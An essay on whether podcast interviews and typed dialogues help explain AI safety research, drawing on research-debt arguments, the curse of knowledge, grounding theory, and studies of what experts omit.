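# Interview podcasts and written dialogues as explanations of AI safety research

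## Originators, explainers and the interview between them

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. A large part of it is alignment research, the study of how to make capable systems pursue what people actually want from them. Researchers publish this work in conference papers and preprints, on personal blogs, and on two connected web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Some explanations of the work are conversations, either podcast interviews in which a host questions a researcher at length about a paper, or dialogues that two people type and publish.

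An originator is the researcher who produced an idea, and an explainer is anyone else who writes or records an explanation of it. In a conversation, a questioner draws the explanation out of the originator and knows enough to ask about what the paper leaves out. Experts often explain badly because they forget what other people do not know, and explainers often produce summaries that are clear but shallow. The hope is that a conversation avoids both problems.

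### Research debt and distillation

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from Chris Olah and Shan Carter's *Research Debt* (2017), an essay in the online machine learning journal Distill. Programmers take on technical debt when they write software quickly in a way that causes trouble later. Olah and Carter saw the same thing in research, and defined research debt as "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor". Interpretive labour is the effort it takes to get an idea from one person to another, and when an author does little of it, readers have to do the rest.

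They argue that a writer explains an idea once, while every reader has to work to understand it. If each of N researchers writes one explanation and reads the other N − 1, the effort per person grows roughly as a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining and b is the effort of understanding one colleague. Putting more effort into explaining lowers b, which saves each person more work as the group grows. Olah estimated that his average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours in all. When researchers put too little effort into explaining, keeping up eventually takes too much work, so they retreat into narrower specialities and the field fragments.

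Olah and Carter listed four forms of research debt, which LessWrong's topic page *Distillation and Pedagogy* reproduces. Important ideas may lack any good explanation. Ideas may remain "undigested", meaning nobody has yet found the analogies and language that would make them easy. A field may be stuck with the first notation it adopted, as physics is with the convention that extra electrons make an object negative. Finally, there may be more papers than anyone can filter, a problem they called noise and thought was the main way experts experience the debt. An interview could plausibly help with the first two, but it does little for notation, and each new three-hour recording adds to the noise.

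Olah and Carter observed in the essay that some people often hold a much more developed version of an idea than the public one, partly because journals have no place for it. If they are right, a good interviewer could draw out that more developed version.

Distillation, the opposite of research debt, is rewriting research so that it takes less effort to understand, ideally without loss of substance. Olah and Carter argued that a good explanation often transforms the idea and can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so a field cannot hand the job to less skilled non-experts. Someone who attempts it without that understanding will probably produce a shallow distillation, a summary that repeats a work's conclusions but loses its reasons, limits or mechanism. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers as a pilot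 for a larger survey and found a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk in nine. He coded them alone and the sample is tiny, but a summary with no caveats has probably left out some that the paper contained.

### Why alignment research is thought to carry such debt

The usual diagnosis starts from where the field publishes. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected what they could find and counted 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites, against 707 alignment preprints. They also found 494 transcripts of lectures and interviews, compared with 420 article summaries from the field's best-known newsletter, so spoken explanation was already a sizeable part of the record. In their account, researchers chose informal channels to exchange ideas quickly, which left the literature scattered and hard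 for newcomers to navigate. Theoretical work, which tends to use the most in-group vocabulary, appeared mostly on the forum, and applied work mostly as preprints.

That picture was already incomplete in 2022, when Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier to look for preprints their first search had missed and found that the number of relevant preprints was growing about as fast as the number of forum posts. It is more incomplete now. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that accepted safety papers at the venues it covers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The forums are still in use, however. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which it calls central platforms for certain communities. Newcomers therefore face large formal and informal literatures, and a survey of one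 can miss the other.

Vocabulary is a further obstacle. The forum post *No, you need to write clearer* contrasts alignment with biology, where an expert can tell a confused newcomer to read a textbook. Alignment has no such textbook because it has no agreed paradigm. It has many approaches, some overlapping and some incompatible, so a writer cannot assume that readers share the starting points of any one of them. Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, argues that explanation has fallen behind the production of knowledge across research generally, not just in alignment.

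All of this is informed opinion more than measurement. The counts show how much there is to read and how widely it is scattered, but not how much effort a newcomer spends understanding a typical piece or how much of that effort a better explanation would save.

### The originator's blind spot

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of judging what it is like not to know something that you know. In *Why Academics Stink at Writing*, Pinker (2014) describes a paper with a table whose columns were labeled DA, DN, SA and SN. He had to leaf back to learn that DA meant "Dissimilar Affirmative". The table had ample room for the full terms, but the author, who presumably read the abbreviations as easily as words, had not thought to write them out.

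The term entered print in economics. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, credit it to their colleague Robin Hogarth and give it an exact form. Suppose a well-informed person has to guess what a less-informed person will predict. The guess can be written as

guess = w × (the informed prediction) + (1 − w) × (the uninformed prediction).

A well-informed person sets the extra knowledge aside completely at w = 0 and behaves as though everyone had it at w = 1. Any w above zero is the curse of knowledge, which experiments have tried to measure and reduce.

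In remarks reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Curse of Knowledge*, Pinker advises writers to show early drafts to a representative reader. He doubts that thinking harder about the reader is enough, and points to findings in social psychology that people are poor at working out what others are thinking even when they try very hard.

Originators also have trouble explaining their work because it takes time. The alignment researcher John Wentworth described his own experience of this in *Call For Distillers* (2022). He had worked out the rough mathematics of a result about two months before he published it, and he spent those months trying to explain it well. He was still not satisfied with the explanation, and he had not yet written anything that conveyed why the result was interesting. Olah and Carter likewise thought that most good researchers neglect distillation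 because it takes energy away from getting results. They gave less weight to the cynical theory that researchers want their work to look difficult.

The originator knows which alternatives failed, which assumption the work depends on most, and how confident they really are. A paper can be correct without including much of this.

### The separate explainer

Wentworth's answer was to recruit other people. An "independent" distiller, in his terms, takes published work and adds the motivation, new examples and intuitive account of the mathematics that its author did not supply. His example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment results and arguments. Such a person has an advantage over the originator because they were recently a reader themselves and can still remember which parts were difficult.

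The disadvantage is that explainers are further from the reasons behind the research, especially when they cover a lot of it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* organises about 800 links into a map of the field. Its compilers say that they are specialists in almost none of it, that they spent about two hours on each entry, and that the result is still too long to read. It is useful as a directory, and several readers thanked them for it. But a commenter who had worked on the research at one of the groups it covers reported that three of the group's outputs appeared with correct links under titles that did not exist, and that a critique listed beside them did not seem to exist either. The titles combined the group's themes plausibly, so an ordinary reader would have had little reason to doubt them.

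Wentworth also described an "adjunct" distiller, who works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking and why. Mark Xu had done this with the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth expected the hard part to be finding a researcher to work with. He suggested trying the arrangement out by interviewing a researcher about some part of their work, then distilling the interview.

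### The joint form

A stronger idea is that the interview can itself be the explanation, rather than raw material for one, as in that suggestion. The originator supplies the content, and the questioner notices what is missing. In an episode of The Inside View, a podcast about alignment, the host tells viewers that MIRI, where his guest Hubinger then worked, is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and then asks for a brief recap of what Hubinger does there. Hubinger answers that he thinks about inner alignment, which he explains as the problem of getting a trained model to adopt the objectives its developers are trying to train into it. The host spelled out the acronym and prompted Hubinger to define his field. Neither step took deep insight, but an expert writing alone could easily have left out both explanations.

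An interviewer may still let unfamiliar terms go unexplained. In *Having the Courage to Explain Research in Plain Language* (2023), a Scholarly Kitchen writer admits that it is flattering when an expert assumes you can keep up, and that it is tempting to let unfamiliar terms go by and look them up later. The writer often resorts to jotting down phonetic versions of what researchers say. This may help the person taking notes, but it doesn't help an audience that needed to hear the question asked. A specialist interviewer can know the jargon so well that they don't notice it needs explaining. The interviewer has to understand the work well enough to see holes in the argument and still notice when a word needs explaining, but that understanding makes such words easier to miss.

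The joint form comes in several formats, which divide the labour differently.

A paper-centred interview follows a particular piece of research. The main example is the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP), which launched in December 2020. Its host, Daniel Filan, talks to researchers about their papers, why they wrote them, and how the work might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe.

A long generalist interview focuses more on the person than on the paper. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, for instance, the host of the podcast run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asks Olah for his personal view of what researchers have learned about how machine learning systems work and what should come next.

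In a written debate, researchers who disagree type to each other in a shared channel while a moderator keeps the discussion on course, and they then publish the log. MIRI's conversations of 2021 are the best-known case in alignment, and LessWrong has since built a feature for written dialogues. Each participant alternates between originator and questioner, and each has a position to defend. This may produce sharper questions than a friendly host would ask, but nobody has the specific job of making sure the reader can follow.

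In a written interview, the two people correspond instead of talking live, and one of them writes up the result. Hubinger did something close to this in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. He wrote the post after what he called "lots of back-and-forth" with Olah, and warned readers that everything in it was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. The originator can correct such a text before it appears, but the explainer chooses the words, so the originator's reasons can again be lost, though the risk is smaller.

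### Two questions

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether people understand a safety result better from an interview between its originator and an explainer than from a paper or summary. The evidence is indirect and bears on two separate questions that advocates of interviews tend to treat as one.

An interviewer's questions may draw out what the originator would otherwise have left out. One can check this by comparing a transcript with the paper it discusses, or by comparing what experts say unprompted with what they say when asked.

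Transcripts alone can't show whether people who only listen to or read an interview understand more as a result, because that depends on the audience.

An interview can draw new material out of an originator without making the research easier for the audience to understand. The originator may supply exactly the step that puzzled the questioner, while a listener who lost the thread ten minutes earlier had no way to interrupt. The new material also takes time to get through, and it comes in the order in which it occurred to two people talking. By Olah and Carter's reasoning, an interview reduces research debt only if it lowers the effort each listener needs to understand the research, however much new material it contains.

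## What theories of conversation predict about interviews

The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues developed a theory of how two people in conversation make sure they understand each other. The theory gives good reason to expect a questioner to improve an originator's explanation, but it also implies that people who only listen may miss much of the improvement.

### Grounding

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argued that speakers and listeners settle on a phrase together. The speaker presents a phrase, and the listener accepts it or signals trouble. If there is trouble, they repair, expand or replace the phrase until both accept it, and then they move on. Philosophers and linguists had tended to use what the paper called the literary model, which treats the speaker as a kind of author who chooses a phrase that ought to work, without the listener's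 help.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call this process grounding. People aim for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes" rather than perfect understanding. Someone who needs directions to a house sets that criterion higher than someone making small talk about where a stranger lives.

In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, from a recorded conversation, a man they call Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles over the end of the sentence. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. They argue that when Barbara checked, Alan had uttered a question but had not yet managed to ask it, because she had heard the last phrase but wasn't sure what he meant. Speakers also look for positive signs that the listener has understood, such as an "uh huh", a fitting reply, or continued attention.

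These signs can be misleading. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who rejects a phrase risks offending the speaker, who evidently thought it was good enough, and risks looking ignorant. Asking also takes extra work. Listeners therefore sometimes say nothing about what they missed, or pretend to understand, and trust that it will become clear later.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested their account on eight pairs of Stanford students. A screen separated the partners, and each had the same 12 cards showing abstract figures. One student, the director, described the figures in order so that the other could arrange the cards to match, and each pair did this six times. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. One of them started with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended with "the ice skater".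 Partners asked for more description at least once in 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last. Earlier experiments had found that people shorten their descriptions less when they talk into a tape recorder, so the partner's replies seem to account for some of the shortening. However, matching cards is much simpler than following a research result, and the students found out after each round whether they had succeeded.

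An invented exchange shows what a repair could add to an explanation of research. A researcher tells an interviewer that her team trained a probe to detect when a language model is lying. The interviewer puts this in his own words rather than just saying "right", and asks if it means the model knows that it is lying. She says that isn't quite right. A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers inside the model as input, and its success shows only that those numbers differ between lies and honest answers. The model may never use the difference. He asks whether the team checked. She says they tried deleting that information and the model's answers barely changed, but the result was messy, so they left it out of the paper.

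Both of them believed he had understood until he offered his paraphrase. A monologue could have defined a probe, and a careful writer might have warned against this misreading, but only by guessing that readers would make it. His wrong paraphrase showed her what to correct, and her correction led him to the question that brought out the unpublished result.

The medium affects how often such repairs happen. In speech, as Clark and Brennan note, a listener can time an "okay" precisely and can interrupt as soon as something goes wrong. On a keyboard, both are harder and changing speakers takes more effort, so people try to do more in each turn. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite a study in which people told a partner how to assemble a water pump. Instructors on the telephone were more likely than those at a keyboard to have their partner identify a part before going on. Someone writing a letter or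 an email can revise each sentence in private but can't see that the reader is lost. A typed dialogue should therefore have better sentences than a podcast and fewer small repairs.

### The listener who cannot interrupt

Grounding ends when the two people talking are satisfied. An overhearer, such as a podcast listener or the reader of a written dialogue, follows the conversation without being able to interrupt it, so he can't affect when that happens. At best, the interview fills in every step the questioner is missing. The overhearer learns the steps that he was missing too, sits through answers to questions he didn't have, and stays lost wherever he lacks a step that the questioner already knew. The explanation therefore helps him only as far as his gaps resemble the questioner's. Experimenters have tested this prediction by having people listen in on conversations.

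The actual situation could be worse than this, because the steps depend on each other. A listener who doesn't know what a classifier is will get little from the correction about probes, even though it cleared up exactly what confused the interviewer.

Conversation can also make an originator's explanation rougher than it would have been in writing. Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation try to minimise their combined effort. It is often quicker to say something incomplete and let the partner ask than to get it right the first time. That suits the two speakers, but if the questioner doesn't need the missing part, nobody asks for it, and the audience gets less than the originator would have written for strangers.

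The shorthand that made the students faster has a similar drawback. Someone who joined a pair in the sixth round would have heard only "the ice skater". A podcast listener who starts at the beginning does hear the longer description first, but he can't tell the speakers if it makes no sense to him. By the third hour, the speakers may be relying on dozens of phrases that only they have accepted.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs thought that lecturers, broadcasters and writers follow a weaker rule than people in conversation. Since they can't find out whether the audience understood, they try to make sure that it *should have been able* to. An originator in an interview has both a questioner, who nods, frowns and asks questions, and an audience, which gives no feedback. It would therefore be natural for the originator to explain to the questioner.

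### How much the questioner should know

A very expert questioner can leave both jargon and missing steps unquestioned, and the originator also adjusts the explanation to what the questioner knows. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston observed a similar problem at research talks, where a speaker may use one or two widely knowledgeable people in the front row as a guide to the whole audience. In The Open Notebook's *Come Again?* (2025), a guide for science journalists, an interviewer named Barber recalls that telling physicists she was a scientist too gave them "permission to stay in the jargon world". The physicists stopped explaining, which could happen even if she skipped no questions.

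An interviewer who knows as little as the audience would avoid this, but would have trouble reaching the hard parts. Miyake and Norman (1978) began *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough* with a seminar they had seen on computer techniques for beginners. The beginners asked few questions, and more expert programmers ended up dominating the discussion. They proposed that the number of questions people ask follows an inverted U as their knowledge increases. People who know far too little lack a framework to form a question, and people who already know the material have nothing to ask.

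They tested this on 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers. Half of them first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands of a text editor. Everyone then read an easy or a hard manual for a different editor, one card at a time, and said aloud every question that came to mind. With the easy manual, the untrained students' questions covered an average of 15.1 concepts, and the trained students' questions covered 5.9. With the hard manual, the trained students' questions covered more concepts, an average of 15.3 compared with 12.5 for the untrained students.

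The gap on the hard manual was small, and it became clear only after Miyake and Norman adjusted for how talkative each student was. The experiment also tested only two levels of knowledge, too few to trace a whole curve, and nobody answered the students' questions, so it could not show where a follow-up would have led. Still, it supports the idea that the best amount for a questioner to know depends on the difficulty of the material. The experiment counted questions without judging how useful they were, and in an interview their quality may matter more than their number. A novice could have asked the researcher what a probe is, but to ask whether her team had checked that the model used the information, he would have needed to know that detecting information doesn't show that the model uses it.

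An expert interviewer can ask questions on the listener's behalf, and experienced interviewers recommend this. The Open Notebook's *Interviewing Scientist Sources* advises journalists to ask simple, clarifying questions even when they know the field, and to tell the scientist how much the audience understands. The technical podcaster swyx, in *How To Podcast*, advises hosts to ask "What is _____?" directly, which he says people often forget to do. He also suggests recapping periodically, since listeners may lack the context that host and guest share. In Clark's terms, the interviewer applies a higher criterion for understanding than he needs for himself.

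This answers a good part of the objection, because a definition helps a beginner whether or not the person who asked for it needed it. But an expert who asks for a definition already knows the answer, so he can't make the sincere mistake from which the researcher learned what to correct. He also can't easily judge whether her reply would satisfy someone who didn't know. He has to imagine that person, so the curse of knowledge affects him too. Asking on the listener's behalf should therefore work best for gaps that are easy to foresee, such as acronyms and technical terms, and less well for misunderstandings that no expert would think of.

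### Fluent without being a researcher

The sociologist Harry Collins has studied how far someone can understand a science without practising it, with himself as the main subject. In 1972 he first interviewed physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including sociologists. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls that he couldn't do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus, but he could discuss the physics over lunch and make reasonable technical judgements.

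Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call this ability interactional expertise, and they distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the research. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* likens it to fluency in the specialists' language. People acquire it by talking with specialists for a long time. In one set of experiments, blind people pretended to be sighted and sighted people pretended to be blind, each before judges from the group they were imitating. The blind people did much better, which Collins attributes to a lifetime of hearing sighted people talk. If he is right, researchers who rarely talk to newcomers should be bad at predicting what newcomers will find confusing.

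Collins tested his own expertise in the same way. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist in the field answered by email. Nine more specialists then read both sets of answers, knowing Collins had written one of them. Seven couldn't tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

In 2015, after several years of being less involved, he repeated the exercise with eight new questions and more people. Markers gave each answer one to four points, for a maximum of 32.

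| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from Collins | Marks from two social scientists outside the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Three other physicists and astronomers | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 20 |

The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as they rated each other, and well above physicists in their own department. The outside social scientists gave everyone about the same mark. An audience of newcomers may also be unable to tell a well-informed interviewer from one who only sounds informed.

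These tests concern one unusually dedicated person, and they mostly measure how well he answers questions. An interviewer has to ask them and notice when a reply is incomplete. Marking other people's answers is closer to that job, and Collins's marks separated the specialists from the outsiders about as sharply as the specialists' own marks did. He also made mistakes, such as marking the physicists down on why a detector might be built underground, because he remembered an explanation that the field had abandoned over the previous decade. That error would have misled readers of a summary he wrote alone, but it might have been useful in an interview, since he would have objected and a physicist could have explained what had changed.

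Collins minded more that he no longer knew many of the people in the field, because he couldn't tell how seriously to take what they wrote. When the physicist Joe Weber published a paper in 1996 claiming new evidence for his earlier detections, Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so far that specialists ignored a paper that looked respectable to outsiders. Collins thinks a few emails can fill a gap in technical knowledge, but this kind of judgement takes years to acquire. An interviewer who has it can ask the originator of a result why colleagues doubt it, whereas a newcomer reading the paper might not know about their doubts.

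Interactional expertise therefore covers much of what a research interviewer needs to follow an originator into the difficult parts, but it doesn't address what the audience needs. Collins passed because he talked like a physicist, and an interviewer who talks like the guest will tend to leave the guest's technical language unexplained. *Interviewing Scientists (2007)*, an article on method in the sociology of science, recommends an approach that suits overhearers better, in which the interviewer prepares extensively, then improvises a "pidgin" with the scientist and negotiates how deep into the science to go. The article proposes this as a way for sociologists to collect data, so it isn't evidence that listeners benefit. But listeners would probably find an improvised pidgin easier to pick up than the specialists' own language.

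### What mathematicians say to each other

Thurston's essay is the best-known account of how much researchers convey in person and leave out of print. He wrote that a mathematician can often explain the solution to a major problem to someone in the same subfield within minutes. A talk to the subfield would take an hour. The paper would be 15 or 20 pages long, and the same people might need hours or days to read it.

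Thurston attributed the difference to how people communicate. Two people talking use gestures, drawings and sound effects, and they can concentrate on whatever needs the most attention. Speakers at talks are more formal, and audiences are often bad at asking the questions that most people have. Writers translate their ideas into symbols and logic, and readers have to translate them back, losing some of the original thinking in the process. Thurston listed several ways to think about a derivative, including the slope of a tangent, a speed, and what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. He argued that the differences between them start to vanish once someone turns them into precise definitions.

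Thurston had seen the consequences in his own work. His early papers on foliations, a topic in geometry, relied on background that few readers shared, and he believed they discouraged graduate students from entering the field. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he tried to put his real thoughts into informal notes, which he sent to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers found the notes inspiring but told him their seminars had spent weeks working out the details of a single section.

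He also said that quick communication depends on shared background. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they would begin to understand. Other parts were quick to explain to analysts but not to topologists, and for many more, nobody present had the background to follow in less than an hour. An interview between two specialists may seem very efficient to them because they rely on background they share, but an outsider who lacks it may be unable to follow.

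Thurston offered recollections, not measurements, and he had a reputation to defend. The mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example in an article criticizing speculative mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration (2026)* points out that people who quote his essay often forget this context. In their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn accepted that he had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate, but they thought he had steered the discussion away from the need for proof in the written record. Their point also applies to interviews, because a listener may learn an originator's way of thinking and still have no means of checking whether the result is right.

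A podcast also keeps only some of what Thurston valued. Audio leaves out drawings and gestures, and only the questioner can direct the conversation, but the audience does hear informal language. swyx has noticed that people dress up their work in formalisms when they write a paper or give a talk, but use their normal words 45 minutes into a podcast.

### Predictions

If interviews are useful because of grounding, most of what a transcript adds to a paper should come right after questions, especially when the interviewer asks for a definition or paraphrases an idea incorrectly. If the researchers being interviewed instead volunteer most of it in long answers to general prompts, the informal setting would explain most of the benefit, and the interviewer's skill would matter less.

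Theories of conversation predict that an interviewer's knowledge will affect which gaps the interview fills. A specialist would hear more about assumptions, failed alternatives and disagreements with colleagues, and would skip definitions unless they habitually ask for them. A generalist interviewing the same researcher would hear more definitions and examples, and fewer reasons for choosing one method over another.

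The overhearer argument predicts that listeners will learn the most when they need roughly the same steps explained as the questioner does, and that the questioner will usually learn more than any of them. It also predicts that many beginners will be unable to follow an interview conducted by a specialist, even if it contains everything the paper left out. If beginners learn as much from that interview as from one pitched at their level, the argument is wrong or at least exaggerated.

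Theories of conversation predict that typed dialogues will have longer turns than spoken interviews and fewer checks that individual terms are understood. Two specialists debating in writing have little reason to explain what they both know, and they should develop shorthand as they go. Outside readers will then probably need someone else to write a summary.

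## Experiments on what experts leave out and what questions recover

The case for interviewing the people who originated an idea assumes that experts misjudge what other people know, and that questions can recover some of what the experts leave out. Psychologists and economists have tested both claims, though rarely on researchers explaining research.

### Guessing what other people know

Camerer and colleagues measured the curse of knowledge using real companies' earnings. 51 students at the Wharton business school read investment reports on eight little-known companies and predicted each one's 1980 earnings per share. Later, other students read the same reports with the actual 1980 figure added and guessed the first group's average prediction. They earned money for accurate guesses, so they had good reason to ignore the actual figure.

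They didn't manage it. Camerer and colleagues scored each guess with a bias index:

bias = (guess − uninformed prediction) / (actual earnings − uninformed prediction).

Suppose the first group predicted $2.00 on average and the company actually earned $3.00. An informed student who guessed that the group had predicted $2.40 would score 0.4, which is an estimate of w in the formula for the curse. Average scores were above zero, so the informed students acted as if the first group had shared some of their knowledge. The task itself didn't cause this bias, because another 31 students made the same guesses without seeing the 1980 figures, and their errors were random.

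One of the reports, on the chemical company Diamond Shamrock, suggests how this happens. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less the next year. Someone who knows that earnings then rose by about 30 cents will probably see that sentence as the key to the report and assume that any careful reader would have used it, but to a reader who doesn't know the outcome, it is one detail among many. A researcher who produced a result is in a similar position, because they know which of the paper's many assumptions turned out to matter.

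Feedback did not reduce the bias. Camerer and colleagues told 13 students the right answer after each company and gave another 19 no feedback, and the two groups were about equally biased. Eight rounds are not many, but the result suggests that researchers who learn how readers misunderstood one of their papers may be no better at predicting what readers will misunderstand in the next.

After trading in a market, informed students made guesses with about half as much bias as those of students working alone, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. They traded in two groups of nine, buying and selling assets that paid out whatever the less informed first group had predicted, so anyone who overestimated what that group knew stood to lose money. The less biased traders seemed to know this about themselves, and they made slightly more than their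 share of bids and offers. A researcher writing alone has no other traders to correct their guesses.

People also seem not to notice that the extra knowledge makes their guesses worse. Camerer later auctioned the earnings figures in preliminary experiments, and the results suggested that people will choose to acquire such information.

### Tapping songs

Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student in psychology at Stanford in 1990, ran the best-known demonstration. She asked some participants to tap out the rhythm of popular songs such as "Happy Birthday" and others to name the songs. The tappers expected listeners to name about half of them. According to the University of Arizona's account, listeners named 3 out of 120, or 2.5%.

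A tapper hears the melody in their head while tapping, but the listener hears only knocks on a table. This set-up heavily affects the size of the gap, because tapping removes the melody and the words, which are most of what makes a song recognisable. A researcher explaining a result can use language, and would have to explain it very badly for 97.5% of the audience not to understand. Newton's experiment, which she reported in an unpublished dissertation, is stronger evidence that people overestimate how well they are communicating than of how large the error usually is. Her listeners, like a paper's readers, also couldn't ask for more information.

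Knowing the other person well can make the error worse. Psychologists found that people considered a friend's or spouse's perspective less carefully than a stranger's, and were more inclined to overestimate how well they had got their meaning across. Alignment is a small field in which interviewers and researchers often know each other, so a host who knows the guest may need to deliberately ask what a stranger would have asked.

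### Predicting how long beginners will take

The organisational psychologist Pamela Hinds (1999) asked people with different amounts of experience with mobile phones, which were then fairly new, how long a first-time user would need for tasks such as saving a voicemail message. The more experience people had, the more they underestimated the time.

Hinds also tried two remedies, which the online-training company OpenSesame describes in a guide for course designers. She asked some experts to recall learning the skill themselves, and she gave others a list of problems that beginners commonly have. Neither remedy made their predictions more accurate. Similarly, Rüdiger Pohl and Wolfgang Hell (1996) found that explicitly warning people about hindsight bias, the tendency to think that one knew all along how something would turn out, did not reduce it.

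The experts in Hinds's study divided the task into as many steps as the beginners did, so they had not forgotten what it involved. They misjudged how hard each step would be. Likewise, an originator might mention every assumption in a proof but give the difficult one only half a sentence. A reader checking for omissions would find none, but a questioner who got stuck there could say so.

Hinds found that people with an intermediate amount of experience predicted how long beginners would take better than experts did. This fits Miyake and Norman's finding that the amount of knowledge that best helps people ask questions depends on how difficult the material is. It also suggests that someone who learned a subject recently may judge an explanation of it better than the originator or a long-established colleague. But Hinds measured time estimates for simple tasks, and a person who can predict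 that a beginner will struggle can't necessarily say why.

The size of the curse varies a great deal between experiments. In one prominent study, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom (2007) found that adults who knew where someone's violin really was thought its owner was more likely to look there, even though she had not seen anyone move it. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt (2014) found a much smaller effect in a series of replications. The direction of the bias is well supported across many tasks, but no single number from these experiments measures how far an alignment researcher overestimates their readers.

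### Experts and beginners as teachers

In *Bothered by Abstraction*, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) tested whether misjudging an audience makes an explanation worse. They had experts and beginners write or give instructions for novices on an electronic circuit-wiring task. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements than the beginners, and fewer concrete ones.

Novices taught by beginners then did better at wiring the circuit they had learned, while those taught by experts did better on a different task in the same field. Hinds and colleagues attributed the second result to the abstract ideas in the experts' instructions, which applied to both tasks.

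The usual complaint about experts therefore seems too simple. Most people who read about a safety technique will never repeat the paper's exact experiment. They want to know whether the idea would work on another model or what it implies about a different technique, which is closer to the second task than the first. An explainer who replaces the originator's abstractions with one vivid example may produce a shallow distillation that is easier to follow but less useful afterwards.

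A questioner might get both kinds of statement by letting the originator explain in general terms and then asking for a concrete case, but Hinds and colleagues did not test that combination. Wiring also has a visible right answer, and their beginners could already do the task they were describing. A newcomer to alignment who explains a theorem may have misunderstood it.

### Cognitive task analysis

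The failed remedies all required experts to imagine someone who knows less. In cognitive task analysis, a trained interviewer takes an expert through a task and asks about each decision, the cues that prompted it and the alternatives. The expert answers questions about their own work and does not have to guess what a novice is missing.

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method, one of many ways to interview experts, in the 1980s. The interviewer first asks for a real incident in which the expert's skill made a difference, and the expert tells the story once without interruption. The two then put the events on a timeline and mark the points where the expert could have acted differently. The interviewer goes back over those points, asking what the expert saw, what they expected to happen and what else they considered. Finally, the interviewer asks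 how the expert's decisions would have changed if details of the story had been different, or what someone with less experience would have missed.

Interviewers use a more direct method for routine procedures. They ask an expert for the main steps in order, then what to do at each step, how to choose between options, and which signs show something is going wrong. They often repeat this with several experts and combine the answers into one list, which another expert checks.

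The method exists because much of what experts know is tacit knowledge, which they use in practice but do not state. With long practice, people stop paying attention to steps they once had to think about, and then have trouble reporting them. The curse of knowledge can produce the same gap in an explanation, but in that case the expert could state the missing step and doesn't realise that anyone needs it. When the knowledge is tacit, the expert may not be able to state the step until a question about a particular case brings it to mind.

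Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the critical decision method to interview neonatal intensive care nurses about cases they had handled. The nurses could often tell that a premature baby had an infection before laboratory tests confirmed it. The interviews produced 70 cues that the nurses had relied on, 25 of which appeared nowhere in the existing medical research or training literature. Of the work on cognitive task analysis, this study comes closest to the claim that people make for research interviews, because it compares what experts said under questioning with what their field had published. However, the nurses had not written that literature themselves, whereas a researcher interviewed about their own paper has already had a chance to put everything in it.

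### How much experts leave out

Maura Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed those surgeons and three others using cognitive task analysis, and combined the results into a list of 46 steps. They compared the films with this list to count the steps each surgeon had left out while teaching.

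| Kind of step | Steps on the full list | Average number left out while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The surgeons were most likely to mention what to do with their hands, but they explained how to do it for only 13% of the action steps. They were much less likely to mention what a surgeon has to know or decide.

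The interviews began with an unprompted account, so Sullivan and colleagues could also measure what the questions added. The surgeons described an average of 20 of the 46 steps before the interviewer began to probe and 31 afterwards, an increase from 44% to 66%. This is the most direct evidence that questions recover what an expert leaves out, since the same people described the same procedure before and after the questioning.

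The result is also modest in some ways. After a structured interview with a trained questioner, the average surgeon had still left out a third of the list, and it took six surgeons to assemble the full list. A new research result may come from only one or two people, so an interviewer often can't fill the remaining gaps by asking someone else.

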